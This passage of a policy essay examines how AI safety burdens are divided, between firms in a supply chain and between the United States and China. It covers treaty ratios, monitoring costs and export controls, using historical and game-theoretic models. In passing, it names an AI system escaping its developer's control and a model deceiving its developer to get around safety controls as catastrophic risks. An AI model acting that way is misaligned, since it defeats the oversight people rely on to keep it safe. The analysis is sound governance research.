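| Provider 0.5, adapting firm 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, a minimum for the adapting firm backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the provider would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it doesn't change what it does. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but the provider does only enough to keep the adapting firm from leaving, and takes all the profit. If the regulator puts a duty on the provider alone, the adapting firm benefits from the provider's extra work without doing more itself.

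When both companies have safety duties, the product is twice as safe as it would be without a rule, and each company's profit is a third higher. Without a rule, each company did too little safety work because it paid the full cost of its own work but received only half the resulting revenue. A private promise wouldn't fix this, because once the provider had done its share, the adapting firm would profit most by adding only 0.25 to the product's safety. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

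They prove that these results don't depend on an equal split. As long as both companies receive part of the revenue, there is a weak duty on the adapting firm alone that makes the product less safe, and a pair of duties that improves both safety and profits. The split does affect who bears the burden. In their own version of the 0.49 case, the companies choose the split that maximizes their joint profit. The provider then does half the safety work but takes 88 percent of the revenue, and the adapting firm makes no profit. Simulations in which the companies also choose how well the product performs give similar results.

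The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, that both companies know each other's costs and that neither breaks the rule. It also leaves out competing providers, who might win over adapting firms with safer AI. Its most important assumption is that the adapting firm can make up for whatever the provider leaves undone. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for an AI system that could help design a weapon or escape its developer's control. The backfiring result therefore applies better to rules for particular uses of AI than to rules for catastrophic risk.

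The three state laws largely avoid the problem by putting their duties on the company that trains the model. A firm that adapts another company's model isn't covered unless it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both, since it has separate rules for high-risk uses. But the regulator in the theoretical model sets a minimum level of safety, while the state laws mostly require companies to disclose and follow levels they have chosen themselves.

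### No ceiling on the total

None of the four laws limits how much risk developers may create together, so no developer has to slow down when another enters the market. The EU can keep an unsafe model off the market, but it has no joint risk allowance to divide among the safe ones. California's legislators wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on" frontier developers taking due care in proportion to the risk, which leaves each company to judge its own share.

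The laws will at least produce some industry-wide figures, because California will publish an anonymized yearly summary of critical safety incidents from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. But most of the incidents that count involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. After a year with no reported incidents, a regulator would therefore still know little about how close the industry had come to disaster.

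The laws also have limited geographic reach. New York's applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. A lab can avoid it by doing none of these there, but would give up a large market. A foreign lab with enough customers at home may accept that loss, and its models would still add to a risk that New Yorkers share.

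## A limit shared by the United States and China

New York can fine a lab that serves New Yorkers, but it has no power over a Chinese lab that sells only in China. A limit on the world's total risk would have to bind both the United States and China, whose labs are not equally advanced.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The best downloadable models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this lag roughly measures the gap between the countries. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record, though a small difference in test scores can represent months of work. These comparisons leave out unreleased models that labs use internally.

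The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

For a shared limit, today's gap between American and Chinese models matters less than what would happen to it if American labs slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a December post, therefore separates what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If most of their progress comes from American work, an American slowdown would slow them too. The evidence is mixed. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov,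 2026) reported that federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts did not think this alone explained their progress.

### Three ways to divide the same cut

Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power for training advanced models and China has 80. They agree on a joint limit of 144 units, a fifth less than they use together now.

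| Rule | United States | China | US gives up | China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ceiling for both | 72 | 72 | 28 | 8 |
| Same percentage cut | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Same cut in units | 82 | 62 | 18 | 18 |

An equal ceiling erases the American lead, an equal percentage cut preserves it, and an equal cut in units makes the lead proportionally larger. A looser ceiling of 90 for each country would bind only the United States, and China could still grow by 10. If the United States stopped at 100 without an agreement while China added 2 units a month, the two countries would be level after ten months.

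The choice of what to measure matters as much as the rule. The American advantage in chips is much larger than 100 to 80, while the two countries' best models are only a few months apart. An equal cap on computing power would therefore take far more from the United States than the gap between the models suggests.

### The naval ratio of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave rival powers fixed, unequal shares of tonnage in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the first three. The treaty also capped each new ship at 35,000 tons and stopped most construction of these ships for ten years.

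The ratio roughly followed the fleets that the countries already had or were building. The United States could most easily have outbuilt the others, but its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap about 846,000 tons of American ships, many of them unfinished. He asked Britain to scrap 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000.

Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions, so Hughes knew how far Japan would compromise. In return for Japan's concession, the three powers agreed not to add fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. This partly compensated Japan for its smaller fleet by making it safer in its own waters.

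The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches, and the navies promptly built cruisers of that size. Governments had to negotiate a second treaty, in London in 1930, to limit the smaller ships. If an AI treaty limited only the computing power used for training, labs would likewise have a strong reason to work on better algorithms or to run existing models for longer on each problem.

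Many Japanese officers resented the ratio as a mark of inferior status. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for all the major navies. The United States and Britain refused, Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty ended in December 1936. A year later Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships were hard to hide and took three or four years to build. A country had to give two years' notice before leaving, so its rivals had time to respond. AI is much harder to monitor. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A lead of a few months also gives rivals far less time to react.

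### What the two governments say they want

The American government wants to stay ahead in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as insisting that the country leads China and everyone else and will continue to. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. That position would rule out a world regulator, but not necessarily a deal between two governments.

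In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that developing countries should have a greater voice in governing it. China also opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

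In climate talks, China argued that developing countries should have lighter duties, as they did under Kyoto. Its AI initiative emphasizes the right to catch up more than exemption from safety rules. An equal right to develop AI fits better with the same ceiling for both countries than with equal percentage cuts, which would keep the ratio between them fixed. A government determined to stay ahead would prefer the percentage cuts. Each government's principle therefore favors the rule under which its own country would give up less.

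These positions also affect what companies think is possible. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely. Rendall and colleagues, however, find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, China might give up less than Americans assume under a limit on only the most advanced systems.

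### Shares in the proposed treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and stop research that advances toward superintelligence. Countries would keep access to today's safe AI applications. Because the ceiling is the same for everyone, the country with the strongest labs would give up the most. Members could also act against countries outside the agreement and, as a last resort, disable their hardware.

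AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than the project would otherwise expect it. As Gan describes the plan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers. Who bears the burden depends on how the pause begins. If both countries stop on the same day, the follower has to stay behind for five years. If each stops when its AI reaches the same level, the leader has to wait while the follower catches up.

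Other proposals offer the follower something in return. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) imagines a consortium whose members share their models. Full membership might require 20 percent of the computing power of today's leading labs and 80 percent of the best scores on standard tests. A country or lab that met only one requirement would get delayed access and fewer votes. A member that broke the rules would lose access within 72 hours of verification.

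This penalty would deter a follower more than a leader. A country that contributed the strongest models would lose relatively little by being cut off from the others' models, although it would also face limits on its computing power. The leader would give up much of its advantage by joining, so it would join only if it valued the others' restraint very highly.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a narrower exchange in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised help with civilian nuclear power to states that gave up nuclear weapons. In the model, when being first is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. Like the Montreal Protocol's fund, this arrangement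 has the richer party compensate the other for restraint, but with knowledge that could later help a competitor.

### How long a country has to respond

A fair division of the burden is of little use if one country can secretly break the agreement and take the lead before the other responds. Gan calculates how much time there would be to respond. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader, so it needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

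Even if the follower keeps every promise during a joint pause, the time it would need to catch up shrinks, because both countries keep installing chips. A secret program that starts one year into the pause would reach the leader's frozen level in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would take 5.7 months.

Gan then asks how good the monitoring has to be. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 in an open race. If inspectors have a probability p of detecting a secret advance in time, cheating is worth

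3.2(1 − p) + p.

This is less than 2.5 when p is above about 32 percent, so inspectors can deter a government that calculates this way even if they miss most violations. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which might alarm its rival more than the model assumes.

Monitoring costs more when inspectors have less time to find a violation. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

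| Month of the pause | Time to respond | Monitoring cost to each country | Will both pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The two countries stop cooperating after month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least until month 31.8, after which the planned restart is so close that cheating no longer brings the same benefit. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. A verified promise to do equal safety research would extend cooperation to about month 25, because safer cooperation is worth more to both sides. *AI 2040* proposes a pause of 60 months.

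The two countries in Gan's model pay equally for monitoring, but they may not benefit equally. Suppose the leader expects to win 60 percent of the strategic advantage in an open race. The follower then gains less from the agreement and more from cheating, and the two can cooperate only until month 2.9. By Gan's formulas, if the leader paid 54 percent of the monitoring bill, the agreement would last about six months, which is twice as long but still very short.

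More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, an agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost. The small gap between American and Chinese models is therefore a problem for verification, even if it makes equal treatment look fairer.

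These durations depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. Higher estimates of the danger don't always help. In a version where racing carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even if it caught the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is no longer worthwhile after 10.4 months.

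Rivals have accepted inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of the 1987 treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. But Gan cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. An inspector who can confirm what a data center is training may also learn how to train it. The leader has more secrets to lose, so giving inspectors equal access to both countries would burden the leader more.

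### When only the leader slows down

Without an agreement, the leading country in Gan's analysis can pause for twelve months before the follower overtakes it. If it spends the pause on safety research, the global probability of catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length lowers the probability only slightly more, to 27 percent, but the two countries can extend it to 24 months, which lowers the probability to 7 percent.

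Those estimates assume that the first country to finish developing advanced AI can end the danger from the other country's program. Without that assumption, the leader's one-year pause leaves the risk at 94 percent and the two-year joint pause leaves it at 79 percent.

Some domestic rules even increase the global risk in the main version of the model. One rule, much like the waiting period that Amodei proposed, makes the leader's labs use older models in their research. It lowers the danger from the leader's own program from 75 to 68 percent when there is no foreign rival. If a foreign rival is racing, the rule raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent, because most of the delay comes late in development, when the follower can catch up at a very dangerous stage. Similarly, the near-halt that was best for three domestic labs would let a foreign follower overtake them after about fourteen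 months.

### Why a country that is behind may gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. The results depend on how hostile the rival states are and how capable the trailing state is.

Suppose, for example, that a disaster would cost each country 100, and that losing the race without a disaster would cost a country 60. If the laggard waits, it expects to lose the race, at a cost of 60. If it deploys an unsafe system now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 percent chance of losing anyway. Its expected cost is then 10 + 36 = 46, so it gambles. If losing the race cost only 20, gambling would have an expected cost of 22, and the laggard would wait. It would also wait if losing cost 60 and the chance of disaster stayed at 10 percent, but the chance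 of winning were only 5 percent, because gambling would then have an expected cost of 61.

In the full model, the shared risk can fall when a hostile and capable laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a system it understands better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so closing the gap increases the risk.

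This complicates the choice between a ceiling of 72 for each country and shares of 80 and 64. A fixed ratio protects the leader's advantage but could give a hostile follower more reason to gamble. The trailing players' unsafe choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* weakly support this, though a government, unlike a player, has generals, advisers and a population to consider.

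### Export controls as an imposed share

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese labs bear most of the burden because they have to train with fewer or weaker chips, though American chipmakers also lose customers. China never agreed to the restrictions and gets no American restraint in return.

Export controls can support a slowdown by giving the leader more time. In Gan's model, they slightly lengthen the longest pause the leader can take, and preventing the follower from copying the leader lengthens it more.

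| Change to the follower | Leader's longest pause | Global risk after that pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Its own research 25 percent slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Rate of copying halved | 15.2 months | 18% |

The first two restrictions represent limits on hardware, and the last represents better protection of research secrets. Gan doesn't estimate what any of them would cost or whether governments could achieve them. The leader also has to use the extra time to slow down. If it extends its lead instead, the controls shift the burden to the follower without making anyone safer.

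Export controls might also help bring about an agreement. The United States could offer to relax them in return for a verified limit, and chips sold openly would be easier to count than smuggled ones.

US export controls give China reason to suspect that any proposed limit is another attempt to keep it behind, and may make China more hostile. They also encourage Chinese companies to make their own chips and do more with less computing power. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to gain a lasting lead by abandoning safety rules. This rapid spread would also shorten any lead that export controls provide.

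In Gan's model, the effect of slowing China's copying depends on how China, the follower, responds. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader extends its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 if nothing else changes. But if it replaces all its copying with equally fast research of its own, it catches up in 6 months, because its progress no longer slows as the gap closes. In that case, the two countries could not start a joint pause at Gan's baseline monitoring cost.
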